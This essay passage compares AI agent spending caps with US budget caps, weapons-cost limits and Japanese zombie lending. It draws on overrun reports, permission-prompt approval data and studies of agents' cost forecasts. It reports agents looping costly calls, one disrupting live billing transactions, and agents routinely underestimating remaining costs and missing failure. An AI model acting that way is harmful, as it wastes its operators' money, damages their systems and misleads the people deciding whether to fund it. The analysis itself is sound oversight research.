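Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause, including those that did not describe an actual overrun. Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 reports. Another 22 involved difficulty seeing what a run was costing. Thirteen involved a context (the text that an agent sends to the model at each step) that kept growing, and another 13 involved storage. Twelve came from software with no proper budget feature, and 11 from sub-agents working in parallel. Six came from settings that the software silently ignored, and six from images that used far more tokens than expected.

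These counts are rough. A second person classified the reports independently, and Khan measured the agreement between the two classifications with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.84 for the kind of report, such as a bug or a feature request, but only 0.44 for the cause, partly because causes overlap. For example, an agent that keeps retrying also tends to build up a longer context, so each attempt costs more than the last.

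Most of the known losses were modest. The largest was about $2,150, lost by a single user. Another user lost $235 in four days when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got stuck in a loop while trying to shorten its context. In one framework, a second model observed the agent and read up to two million tokens in a single call.

Developers often fixed the faults within a day or two of a report. Khan adds that the catalogue contains no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is to be expected, because users whose caps work have no reason to file bug reports.

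The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan chose the projects partly because they had budgets or reports of overspending, and nobody knows how many runs finished without trouble. The number of reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but agent use was also growing quickly. The catalogue leaves out commercial products that keep their bug reports private, such as the programming tool Cursor.

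Khan partly addressed the bias with a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without regard to budgets. Twelve of them had similar reports, although only one person classified them this time. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to the original 21 projects. This doesn't mean that 60% of agents overspend, because one user's report is enough to count a project with thousands of users.

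### How quickly a control acts

Controls differ in when they check spending, and so in how much an agent can spend before they take effect.

| Control | When it acts | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length for an answer | While the model writes | Any number of further calls |
| Limit on steps or turns | Before each step | Expensive steps |
| Money reserved before a call | Before each call | Charges above the estimate |
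| Money counted after a call | After each call | One call, or several in parallel |
| AWS budget that withdraws access | When AWS refreshes its budget data | Possibly hours of spending |
| Alert | When spending reaches a threshold | Everything until somebody responds |

GitHub's session limit for Copilot belongs with the controls that count money after a call, since it lets a response already under way finish.

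Vendors can also enforce limits on their own servers, where a mistake in the customer's code can't bypass them. Khan describes OpenAI's organisation-wide spending limits, Anthropic's workspace limits and the budgets on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, as stronger than any limit in the customer's own software. But these limits can't give each agent in a session its own budget, and no vendor can limit what a customer spends with its competitors. Khan therefore suggests using a vendor's limit as the outer limit, with a separate check inside the agent's software.

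A spending limit may take effect too late even if nobody can bypass it. AWS customers can set a budget action that withdraws access to a service when spending reaches a threshold. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports a practitioner's warning that AWS evaluates these actions only when it refreshes its budget data. Somebody with a stolen key could keep spending for hours before being blocked, long enough to run up the entire $14,000 bill under discussion. AWS's activity log records a call within minutes, but the cost takes about a day to appear in the billing data. An alert on unusual activity can therefore arrive many hours before an alert on cost.

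Such a delay matters more when an agent spends quickly. *Agent Contracts* describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The team had set no budget and wasn't monitoring costs. The agents spent about $4,300 a day on average, so even an alert based on day-old data could have saved most of the money if someone had acted on it.

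An accounting agent at a global financial-services company spent about $50,000 in under an hour. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, describes the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The company used the agent to sort out discrepancies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 API calls. No attacker was involved. The agent could also write to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

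These figures work out to about $3.30 a call and at least four calls a second, or more than $800 a minute. Someone who read an alert within a minute and took another 14 minutes to find the right switch would have stopped the agent after it had spent about $12,500. Billing data that arrived the next day would have come too late to limit the spending.

Churchill recommends checking a spending limit before every paid call and limiting how many calls an agent can make in a given time. At the average rate, a $100 cap would have stopped this agent after about 30 calls, in less than ten seconds. Even a cap checked only after each call would probably have let through just a few extra calls, at about $3.30 each.

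## Caps that the people who set them can raise

A job can still cost more than $100 even if a control stops the agent promptly at that amount, because somebody can usually raise the cap and restart the agent. If that person also set the cap, reaching it amounts to a request for her to decide whether to continue. How much the cap saves depends on how often she decides to stop and on what happens if she doesn't decide.

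Suppose an operator has 100 runs that would cost $10 each without a cap. She caps them at $5, reviews each run when it stops, and raises the cap to $10 for 80 of them. She spends 80 × $10 + 20 × $5 = $900 instead of $1,000, so she saves 10% even though she raises the cap four times out of five. But if each decision takes three minutes and her time costs $60 an hour, the 100 decisions cost $300, three times the saving. The cap is worthwhile only if some of the runs she stops would have cost far more than $10, or if the interruptions lead her to set better tasks.

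Companies seldom publish decisions to raise their own caps, but governments have to. The United States has put caps on its spending, its borrowing and the cost of its weapons, and anyone can look up when it raised them and by how much.

### Caps that Congress sets for itself

In August 2011 Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which capped discretionary spending for each year up to 2021. Discretionary spending is the money Congress approves each year for defence and most government departments, not pensions or interest on the debt. The Act also gave a bipartisan committee a few months to find at least $1.2 trillion in further savings, with automatic cuts to follow if it failed. The committee didn't reach agreement, and the caps for later years fell by roughly another $90 to $100 billion a year.

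Congress had set the caps by ordinary law and could change them the same way. It did so in four two-year budget deals, in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The table gives the caps in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Cap in the 2011 Act | After the automatic cuts | After the later deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,066 | 967 | 1,012 |
| 2015 | 1,086 | 995 | 1,014 |
| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,017 | 1,067 |
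| 2017 | 1,131 | 1,040 | 1,070 |
| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 |
| 2019 | 1,182 | 1,091 | 1,244 |
| 2020 | 1,208 | 1,119 | 1,288 |
| 2021 | 1,234 | 1,145 | 1,298 |

Congress raised the cap in each of these years, and the two-year increases grew from about $63 billion in the first deal to about $320 billion in the last. By 2018 a department could reasonably plan on another increase.

The caps probably still lowered spending for a while. The first two deals reversed only part of the automatic cuts, so the caps for 2014 to 2017 stayed below those in the original Act. Discretionary spending fell from about $1.35 trillion in 2011 to about $1.17 trillion in 2015. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the 2009 stimulus programme were winding down, and the House of Representatives elected in 2010 wanted cuts regardless. The automatic cuts are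 stronger evidence that the law lowered spending. Few members of either party liked them, yet about $85 billion of them took effect in March 2013 because Congress could not agree on a replacement in time.

Congress undid the automatic cuts by raising the caps, which did not cover money for wars and emergencies. Over all eight years, the raised caps total about $9.20 trillion, almost the same as the $9.17 trillion Congress first set in the 2011 Act. A cap can therefore hold spending down even if the people who set it raise it every time, provided that each raise is smaller than the increase they would have chosen with no cap to start from.

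The federal debt limit caps what the Treasury may borrow, and Congress has raised, extended or redefined it about 80 times since 1960. In July 2025 Congress raised it by $5 trillion, to $41.1 trillion. If Congress refused to raise the limit, the Treasury would be unable to pay for spending that Congress has already approved, so hardly anyone expects it to refuse for long.

The debt limit has affected spending mainly through the concessions one party could win from the other in return for raising it. The Budget Control Act was one such bargain, capping spending while letting the Treasury borrow about $2.1 trillion more. In 2023 Congress again paired a suspension of the limit with spending caps, this time for two years. But the July 2025 increase came in a tax and spending law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to add more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years. How the parties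 used the chance to bargain depended on who held power. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that the delay in raising the limit in 2011 also increased the Treasury's borrowing costs by about $1.3 billion that year.

### Weapons that have to justify themselves

Congress must raise the debt limit before the Treasury can borrow beyond it. Congress tried to make cancellation the normal outcome for weapons programmes that cost too much. At first, the Nunn–McCurdy Act of 1982 only required the Pentagon to report large overruns. Its sponsors hoped that bad publicity would make officials reconsider. Senator John Tower compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks."

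The law measures breaches against cost estimates instead of a fixed sum. A "critical" breach occurs when the average cost of a weapon rises at least 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original one. Since 2009 the Secretary of Defense has had to end a programme after a critical breach unless he certifies in writing that it is essential to national security, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that managers can control costs, and that the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it. A certified programme must win approval again for a stage it had already passed.

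Terminations have still been rare. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service report, lists 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. Three terminations followed: the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008, and the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a set of ground radios after the 2009 change. A naval missile-defence programme that ended in 2001 brings the total to four.

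Even four may be too high a count. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) examined 74 breaches by 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009. It named only two programmes that the Pentagon had declined to recertify. Five others had ended, among them the VH-71, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the cause. Eighteen programmes breached more than once, and one satellite programme did so four times.

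More than half of the breaches from 2007 to 2015 came after production had begun. By then the Pentagon had paid for most of the development, and it had to either pay for the weapons themselves or have little to show for the money. The poor run that reached its $100 cap left its operator in the same position. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, calls certification a "box-checking exercise". The official who certifies a program also heads the department that wants the weapon.

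Breaches have become less frequent. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997, and 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012. The 2016 report found that few analysts credited the threat of termination for the decline. It lists better cost estimates, fewer new programmes and tight budgets among the likelier reasons, so the Budget Control Act may have contributed.

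Some of the law's effects on spending are odd. The manager of a Marine Corps helicopter programme reportedly said that it had cut its planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach. This saved money, though perhaps not in a way Congress would have chosen. A programme can also breach a threshold when the price of each weapon falls. After the Pentagon nearly halved an order for small bombs, the price of a bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the development costs were spread over fewer bombs. The average cost per bomb, including development, therefore rose by 17%, enough to breach the lower, "significant" threshold.

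The law's largest recent test was Sentinel, the missile that is to replace the Minuteman III in America's nuclear arsenal. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the programme to cost $78 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sentinel ICBM Costs "Unacceptable and Unsustainable," Say Critics* (2024). In 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the programme had breached the critical threshold. The first reported overrun was 37%, according to the association's *Sentinel ICBM Exceeds Projected Cost by 37 Percent*.

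By July of that year the Pentagon's cost office put the programme at $140.9 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate and more than three times the overrun that makes a breach critical. Most of the extra cost was in the launch sites and control centres. The Pentagon certified the programme anyway. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review* adds that William LaPlante, the official in charge of buying weapons, withdrew the programme's approval for full-scale development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it.

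The review changed the programme without stopping it, and left the new limit vague. GAO reported in 2026 that the Air Force expected to spend at least $141 billion but that the real cost was still uncertain. In February, Losey (2026) wrote in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that a new approval decision would come by the end of the year. In the autumn, more than two years after the Pentagon decided to continue, the new cost figures were not ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

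### How companies changed their AI budgets in 2026

Uber's experience with AI agents resembles the early years of a troubled weapons programme, but it took only a few months. The company set a budget for AI coding tools for all of 2026 and had used it up by April. It had also encouraged the spending. Fortune (2026) describes an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used AI tools. Employees have little reason to stay within an annual budget when spending more moves their team up the ranking.

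Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each coding agent, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June. An employee who uses two agents can therefore spend $3,000 a month. Staff can track their spending on a dashboard and ask for permission to exceed the cap, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Caps AI Coding Costs After Exhausting Annual Budget*.

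Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, argues that Uber must have set its annual budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. On that view, the company merely corrected a wrong estimate. But Uber also rewarded use through its leaderboard, so it had some reason to expect heavy use. The budget could have been both a wrong estimate and a soft constraint.

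The new caps are fairly generous. Willison calculates that two tools at $1,500 a month each come to $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package of an Uber software engineer in the United States. His own heavy use, about $1,000 a month with each of two vendors, would be well under the caps. Limits this high affect only the biggest spenders, and may not restrain even them if Uber often grants permission to exceed the limits. Uber has not said how often it does.

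Other employers also tightened control over AI use. Walmart had let staff use an in-house agent without limit, but then restricted them to a set number of tokens. Constantin reports that AT&T began restricting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and that Meta, which had held an internal competition for token use, curbed spending on Anthropic's models and other tools. Microsoft began cancelling most of its Claude Code licences and moved engineers to its own GitHub product. Amazon dropped its usage leaderboard after reportedly spending $500 million on AI in one month with no caps.

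This counts against the expectation that caps on AI only ever rise. These companies changed course within months, whereas Hungarian ministries covered losses for years. One reason may be that the companies cut future allowances instead of refusing money for work already under way. An employee who starts July with a smaller allowance has no half-finished July project to justify asking for more. A firm that cuts a token allowance also lacks most of the motives that lead a state to rescue a large employer.

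However, a lower cap can be softer than a higher one. Suppose one company cuts its monthly allowance from $2,000 to $500 but approves every request for more, while another raises its allowance from $500 to $1,000 and approves none. The first company has the lower cap but the softer constraint. News reports give the level of the caps and sometimes mention that exceptions exist, but they don't give the number of exceptions, which an economist would need to judge how hard the caps are.

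Rapid growth in spending makes the reports even harder to interpret. A consultant at Bain & Company said in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) that token costs at the large firms she advises had been doubling almost every other month. At that rate, spending would exceed a budget set 50% above its current level in about five weeks. If a firm then raised the budget, its accounts would not show whether it was responding to a bad forecast, useful new work or waste.

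### Wallets that refill and bills that shrink

Requiring an operator's approval to raise a spending cap does not restrain an agent if the operator has given that approval in advance. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, kept a prepaid balance for his coding agent and set it to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Jenkins checked his phone at a restaurant and found that a weekend's coding had cost $1,000, charged to his card without anyone asking him.

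The refill turned prepaid credit, normally a hard limit, into a way of paying in instalments. This caused no serious trouble because Jenkins was working with the agent and checked the total soon enough. With the accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour, the same wallet would have refilled about every 70 seconds. An operator who uses automatic refills also needs a daily or monthly cap on their number, and that cap has to block further refills once it is reached.

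Most of Maxio's staff hit limits and have to ask for approval, but Jenkins does not. He could have given himself the same limit, but the article says he instead began sending simple jobs to cheaper models and installed tools that make the model answer in very few words. He thinks one of these tools cuts token use by 70%. The surprise changed how he worked even though no cap had stopped him. An alert at $500 might have had the same effect sooner and for half the price.

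Jenkins also complained that Claude has no refund button and no way to dispute a charge. Vendors do sometimes forgive part of a bill. Amazon, for example, reduced a $6,531 AWS bill that one customer received in 2026. This comes close to a rescue in Kornai's sense. A vendor can have good commercial reasons for one, since the computing costs the vendor less than the listed price and an angry customer may leave.

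It is hard to tell from public stories whether customers can count on such write-offs. People who got one are more likely to talk about it than people who paid in full, and vendors don't say how many requests they refuse.

### What people approve when an agent asks

Nobody has published evidence on how operators respond when an agent reaches its cap and the software offers to raise it. The nearest evidence comes from the permission prompts that Claude Code has traditionally shown users before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

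Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high rate could reflect good judgement. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and once per session it replaced a prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a product to promote, a classifier that reviews actions in place of the user and blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session fits a familiar pattern in which people stop reading a question after answering yes to it many times.

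Users treat bigger questions differently, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands, take longer to read and commit the user to more.

Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new ones. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on AI research, a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it only a few times. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something looks unusual. They seem to keep control by watching for trouble instead of checking every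 step.

The 97% figure can't be used to estimate how often operators raise caps, because approving an action differs from raising a budget. An operator who lets an agent delete a file agrees to one change that uses very few tokens, while one who raises a cap from $5 to $20 agrees to whatever the agent does with the next $15. Seeing the price may also make an operator think harder, though it may not if her employer is paying.

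The two kinds of prompt suggest that people may review spending more carefully if software asks less often and tells them more. Software that stops a $100 job every $5 and shows a button to continue will produce 19 prompts, and the later ones may get as little attention as the fiftieth permission request. Software that stops once, at $50, and shows what the agent has finished and how much more it expects to spend gives the user something more like a plan to review. An inexpensive experiment could compare the two designs.

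### How to measure whether a cap is soft

In their 2003 survey, Kornai, Maskin and Roland consider how economists can observe softness, and their indicators apply fairly easily to agents. The most direct is the share of runs that continue after reaching their cap. The others are the size of the raises and how likely the people under the cap think a raise is, which is *s* in the earlier model.

Suppose a company caps each run at $5, and 200 runs reach the cap in a month. It lets 150 of them (75%) continue, and these spend another $4 each on average, or 80% of the cap. If employees had guessed beforehand that a run that reached the cap had only a 20% chance of getting more money, the company could still get most of the benefit of a strict cap, at least until they noticed the actual rate.

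The share of runs continued past the cap has to be a share of all runs that reached it, including those for which nobody requested more money. If 100 runs reach their cap, employees request more money for 20, and the company grants 18, it approves 90% of requests but continues only 18% of capped runs. Employees may have learned to ask only when they have a strong case, and the high approval rate would then be a sign that the cap works.

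Raises should also be measured from the first cap, not the latest one. An operator who raises a $100 cap by 20% five times ends up with a cap of about $249, though each raise seems modest. The Pentagon used to avoid breaching the legal limits on cost overruns by revising the estimate used to measure them. After Congress required overruns to be measured against the original estimate as well, reported breaches rose to 17 in 2005, and 13 of them were against the original estimate, according to GAO.

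| Indicator | Congress's spending caps, 2014–2021 | Weapons programmes | AI agents in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often spending continued past the cap | 8 years out of 8 | After up to 21 of 24 critical breaches, 2007–2015 | Not published |
| Size of the raise | 2% to 15% of the reduced cap | 81% for Sentinel | Not published |
| Chance of a raise, as the people under the cap saw it | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

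All three are missing for agents. The closest published figure comes from a survey by WitnessAI, an AI security company, which Lichtenberg cites. In the past year, 68% of American companies had at least some AI projects go over budget, and about a third said this happened "mostly or always". This rate combines overruns caused by weak controls, bad forecasts and deliberate decisions to raise the cap, and it leaves out projects that stopped at their limit.

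The first two indicators would be easy to produce. Software that stops a run at its cap has already recorded the cap, the amount spent and whether the run continued, and a company that handles requests for higher limits through an administrator has a record of every answer. An employer could produce the third by asking staff, as they launch a run, how likely they think the company is to pay for an overrun, and comparing their answers with what it later decides.

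## Paying to continue work that is failing

Repeated raises can cost a company far more than refusing the first one. In the earlier $100 example, a poor run needed exactly one raise, and the company knew this when it paid. In practice, someone has to forecast how much more money a run needs, and the forecast can be wrong several times in a row.

### One more $100

Suppose a poor run reaches its $100 cap and the agent expects to finish with another $100. The finished work would be worth $150 and the partial edits are worth $10, so the operator pays. At $200 the run is still unfinished, and the agent again expects to need $100. The operator faces the same choice and pays again, and the run finishes after she has spent $300 on work worth $150.

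| Raises so far | Total spent | If the run has finished | If she stops it unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | – | loss of $90 |
| One | $200 | loss of $50 | loss of $190 |
| Two | $300 | loss of $150 | loss of $290 |
| Three | $400 | loss of $250 | loss of $390 |

The operator's mistake was the first raise, which she would have refused had she known that the run needed two. The second raise was correct, since it cost $100 and made the work worth $140 more. She did not fall for the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people keep paying because of what they have already spent.

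A cap that nobody can raise would have limited her loss to $90, however wrong the forecast was. It gives this protection even if it deters no one. In the earlier mix of 60 good runs and 40 poor ones, the company makes nothing if each poor run needs two raises and gets them. Stopping every poor run at the first cap still earns the company $2,400. If every poor run needs either one raise or two, the strict cap is more profitable when more than 40% of them need two.

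Smaller raises make this problem worse, because each one is easier to justify. Finishing the run adds $140, so a $100 raise is justified only if it has at least a 71% chance of finishing the run, while a $20 raise needs only about a 14% chance. An operator who trusts an optimistic forecast can keep approving $20 raises, and after seven of them she has spent the whole $140 that finishing would add.

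### How well agents forecast their own costs

The cost of a run is hard to predict partly because the same agent can spend very different amounts on the same job. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on eight models 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified and ran each agent four times on each problem. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

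Success rates rose slightly between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off as spending increased. In the expensive runs, agents more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Agents also used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. Hard problems may simply require more reading, but Bai and colleagues suspect that the models could not reliably recognise a hopeless task.

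Software experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a person only roughly predicted how many tokens agents would use. On about 11% of the problems estimated at over an hour, agents used fewer tokens than on the average problem estimated at under 15 minutes.

The researchers then asked the agents to forecast their own token use. Each agent could inspect the code and run commands before answering, but could not attempt the repair. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so the forecasts explained at most about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to guess too low, especially for the text they would have to read. Forecasting also cost money. Most models used less than half as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair, but two older Claude models used more than twice as many.

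Measuring a trial run seems to predict costs better than asking the agent to estimate them. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that one trial run, costing 11 cents, predicted spending on the same task under other instructions and settings to within about 36%. Without any measurement, the typical error was 161%. A trial run helps an operator choose the first cap for a task she expects to repeat. It is less useful once a run has gone wrong, because she then needs to know how much more that particular run will cost.

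### Asking again at every step

An agent might forecast better once it has done some of the work. Lin and colleagues tested this in *BAGEN*, a June 2026 study that shares three authors with Bai's. They let an agent work without a budget, recorded every step, and replayed the record to the same model one step at a time. After each step, the model saw what it had done and how many tokens it had used, and estimated a lower and upper bound on the tokens it still needed. It could answer "impossible" if it thought it could no longer finish within a stated budget. The researchers knew how each run had ended, so they could check every answer. Replaying the runs also kept the tokens used for forecasting separate from those used for the work.

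The researchers tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on SWE-bench and three other tasks. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. In Search-R1, it answers questions that may take several searches. In Warehouse, it manages stock for a simulated electronics distributor and has to forecast money, time and storage space instead of tokens. They recorded 64 runs per model on SWE-bench and 128 on each of the other tasks.

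In all 20 combinations of model and task, the agents underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models tended to be more optimistic. However, the models that solved more problems didn't always forecast costs more accurately. On SWE-bench, Opus solved more problems than GPT-5.2 (72% versus 58%), but the true remaining cost fell within Opus's predicted range less often (30% of the time versus 44%).

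The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Late warnings still have some value. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had stopped each run the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

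Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose a company launches 100 runs at $100 each, and 40 of them fail and produce nothing. In the worst case, with the smallest saving and the largest loss of successes, the company saves 28% on the failures, or $1,120, and loses 4.2 successes. If each success is worth $200, the lost successes cost $840, so the company still gains. It would lose money if each success were worth more than about $267.

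The results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs | Estimates that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 0% to 1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | none |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 3.9% to 14.8% |

The overall savings come largely from Warehouse, where the researchers deliberately made half of the targets unreachable. With GPT-5.2, the savings were 64% overall but only about 20% on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench results are more relevant to a company that uses agents for programming. The absence of false alarms there is encouraging, but the results are based on few failures. Opus failed 18 of the recorded runs, and the rule would have stopped seven of them.

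The models also had their reasoning set low or turned off, and stronger ones have since appeared, so current agents may forecast better. Training can also help. After the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 794 examples from Sokoban, its accuracy at judging whether a puzzle was still solvable within the budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%. It remained much worse at predicting how much more it would need. After further training, its predicted range contained the true amount 47% of the time. Models also kept only 17% to 36% of their forecasting score when they moved from one kind of task to another.

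### Japanese banks and their insolvent borrowers

Better forecasts help only if the person paying is willing to act on them. Japanese banks in the 1990s knew their borrowers well but had strong reasons to keep lending to failing firms.

Share prices in Japan fell by about 60% in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992. Many firms could no longer repay their loans. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) explains why the banks didn't cut them off. International rules required a bank to hold a minimum amount of capital, which absorbs its losses. If a bank classed a ¥1 billion loan as "at risk", it usually had to set aside ¥700 million against it. If it eased the terms of the loan instead, it had to set aside at most ¥150 million. A bank close to its minimum could stay above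 it by easing the terms and keeping the borrower in business.

One way to keep a failing firm alive was to lend it the money to pay interest on its existing loans, a practice called evergreening. Interest rates were so low that this took little new money. Economists call the firms that survived on such help "zombies".

Peek and Rosengren (2005), in *Unnatural Selection*, looked for evergreening in records of loans to companies on the Tokyo stock exchange. They checked whether each bank had increased its lending to each borrower during the year, and how this related to the health of the bank and the borrower. A draft by Peek and Rosengren (2003) used 96,565 such observations from 1993 to 1999. They found that less profitable firms were more likely to get additional credit, after allowing for the firm's size, industry and sales growth, among other things.

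The draft's estimates imply that, at a bank comfortably above its capital minimum, a firm had about 30% higher odds of getting more credit than an otherwise similar firm whose return on assets was five percentage points higher. At a bank within one point of its minimum, the weaker firm's odds were about 49% higher, although the evidence for this extra effect is weaker.

These banks don't seem to have been backing promising firms that others had overlooked. Between 1996 and 1998, the shares of firms that received more credit did about 2.4% worse over the following year than those of comparable firms. The pattern was strongest for a firm's main bank, which usually knew it best. Insurers and other non-bank lenders with no corporate ties to a firm had less to gain from keeping it in business if it was failing, and they were not significantly more likely to lend to weak borrowers.

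Hiding losses was probably not the only reason banks favoured weak firms. Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016), in *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005) "Unnatural Selection"*, reanalysed the original study's data. That study used one coefficient to measure how much more strongly poorly capitalised banks favoured weak firms, but in that type of model the size of the effect also depends on the other variables. Inoue and colleagues calculated the effect directly and confirmed that poorly capitalised banks favoured weak firms more strongly. They also found that better-capitalised banks favoured weak firms, which concern about capital ratios can't easily explain. Government pressure may have contributed. Peek and Rosengren cite press reports that Japan's financial regulator urged Shinsei, a bank with stricter lending standards, to act more like other banks.

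### What failing firms cost healthy ones

A bank that keeps a failing firm open may also harm that firm's competitors. The failing firm holds on to workers and customers, which pushes wages up and prices down for everyone else in the industry. Healthy firms then have less reason to expand.

To test this, Caballero and colleagues needed a way to identify zombies that didn't depend on how well firms were doing. They estimated the lowest interest bill that each firm could plausibly have had, assuming very favourable rates, and compared it with what the firm paid:

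interest gap = (interest paid − lowest plausible interest) / total borrowing

They counted a firm with a negative gap as a zombie, since only a subsidy could explain such a low interest bill. For example, a firm that owes ¥10 billion and should pay at least ¥200 million in interest, but pays ¥150 million, has a gap of −0.5% of its debt.

They applied the test to roughly 1,800 to 2,500 listed firms a year from 1981 to 2002. Until 1993, between 5% and 15% of firms were zombies. In every year after 1994, more than 25% were, though these firms held only about 15% of all assets. In construction, one of the worst affected industries, the zombies' share of assets rose from about 4% to 20%. In manufacturing, which faced more foreign competition, it rose from 3% to nearly 10%.

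Healthy firms invested less and hired more slowly in industries with more zombies. Caballero and colleagues estimate that between 1993 and 2002 a typical healthy wholesaler missed out on investment worth 43% of its capital, or more than three and a half years of normal investment. Their more cautious estimate is 17%. The evidence on hiring is weaker, and that effect is no longer statistically significant after allowing for each firm's sales growth.

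Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2020), in *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending*, argue that results of this kind can arise even if zombies harm nobody. Suppose five firms earn returns of −8%, 1%, 3%, 3% and 9%, and economists class those with negative returns as zombies. The four healthy firms average 4%, 12 points above the one zombie. Then a bad year lowers every return by two points. The firm that earned 1% now counts as a second zombie, and the gap between the two averages shrinks to 8.5 points. Every firm's return has fallen by the same amount, but the smaller gap makes it look as if the increase in zombies hurt the healthy firms.

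Caballero and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking only at interest payments. But banks mostly subsidise firms that are doing badly, so the measure may still reflect performance indirectly. Still, a similar test on American firms from 1995 to 2004 found no effect on investment, which suggests that the method doesn't produce the result automatically, though Caballero and colleagues warn that their American debt data were limited.

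*Credit Misallocation During the European Financial Crisis* (2018), by Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini, used records of almost every lending relationship between Italian banks and firms from 2008 to 2013. It found that banks with too little capital cut lending to healthy firms but not to zombies, much as in Japan. But a later version of the study found that having more of these weak banks did not slow the growth of healthy firms. Lending to the weakest firms in a recession also helped to keep supply chains and local spending going. *Does Zombie Lending Impair Innovation* (2024) cites studies on both sides and treats the wider effects as unsettled.

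An agent's failing run doesn't affect wages or prices, but it can take money from other runs that share its allowance. Suppose the company in the $100 example has a fixed budget and can always find new tasks, 60% of which make good runs. If it stops poor runs at the cap, a new run gains $24 on average. Raising the cap by $100 uses money that could have paid for a new run, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing is above about 89%, compared with 71% when there is enough money for new runs.

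### A hidden loss and a bad forecast

The banks and the operator in the $100 example both keep paying for work that is failing, but for different reasons. Many of the banks probably knew that their borrowers were in trouble, even if some hoped for a recovery. The operator believes that another $100 will finish the job.

The models in *BAGEN* made optimistic forecasts even though they had no obvious incentive to hide a failure. The runs they were forecasting had already ended, so optimism could not get them more money. The cause might be a tendency learned in training or an inability to judge the work. In either case, an agent can request too much money without having a motive like a bank's.

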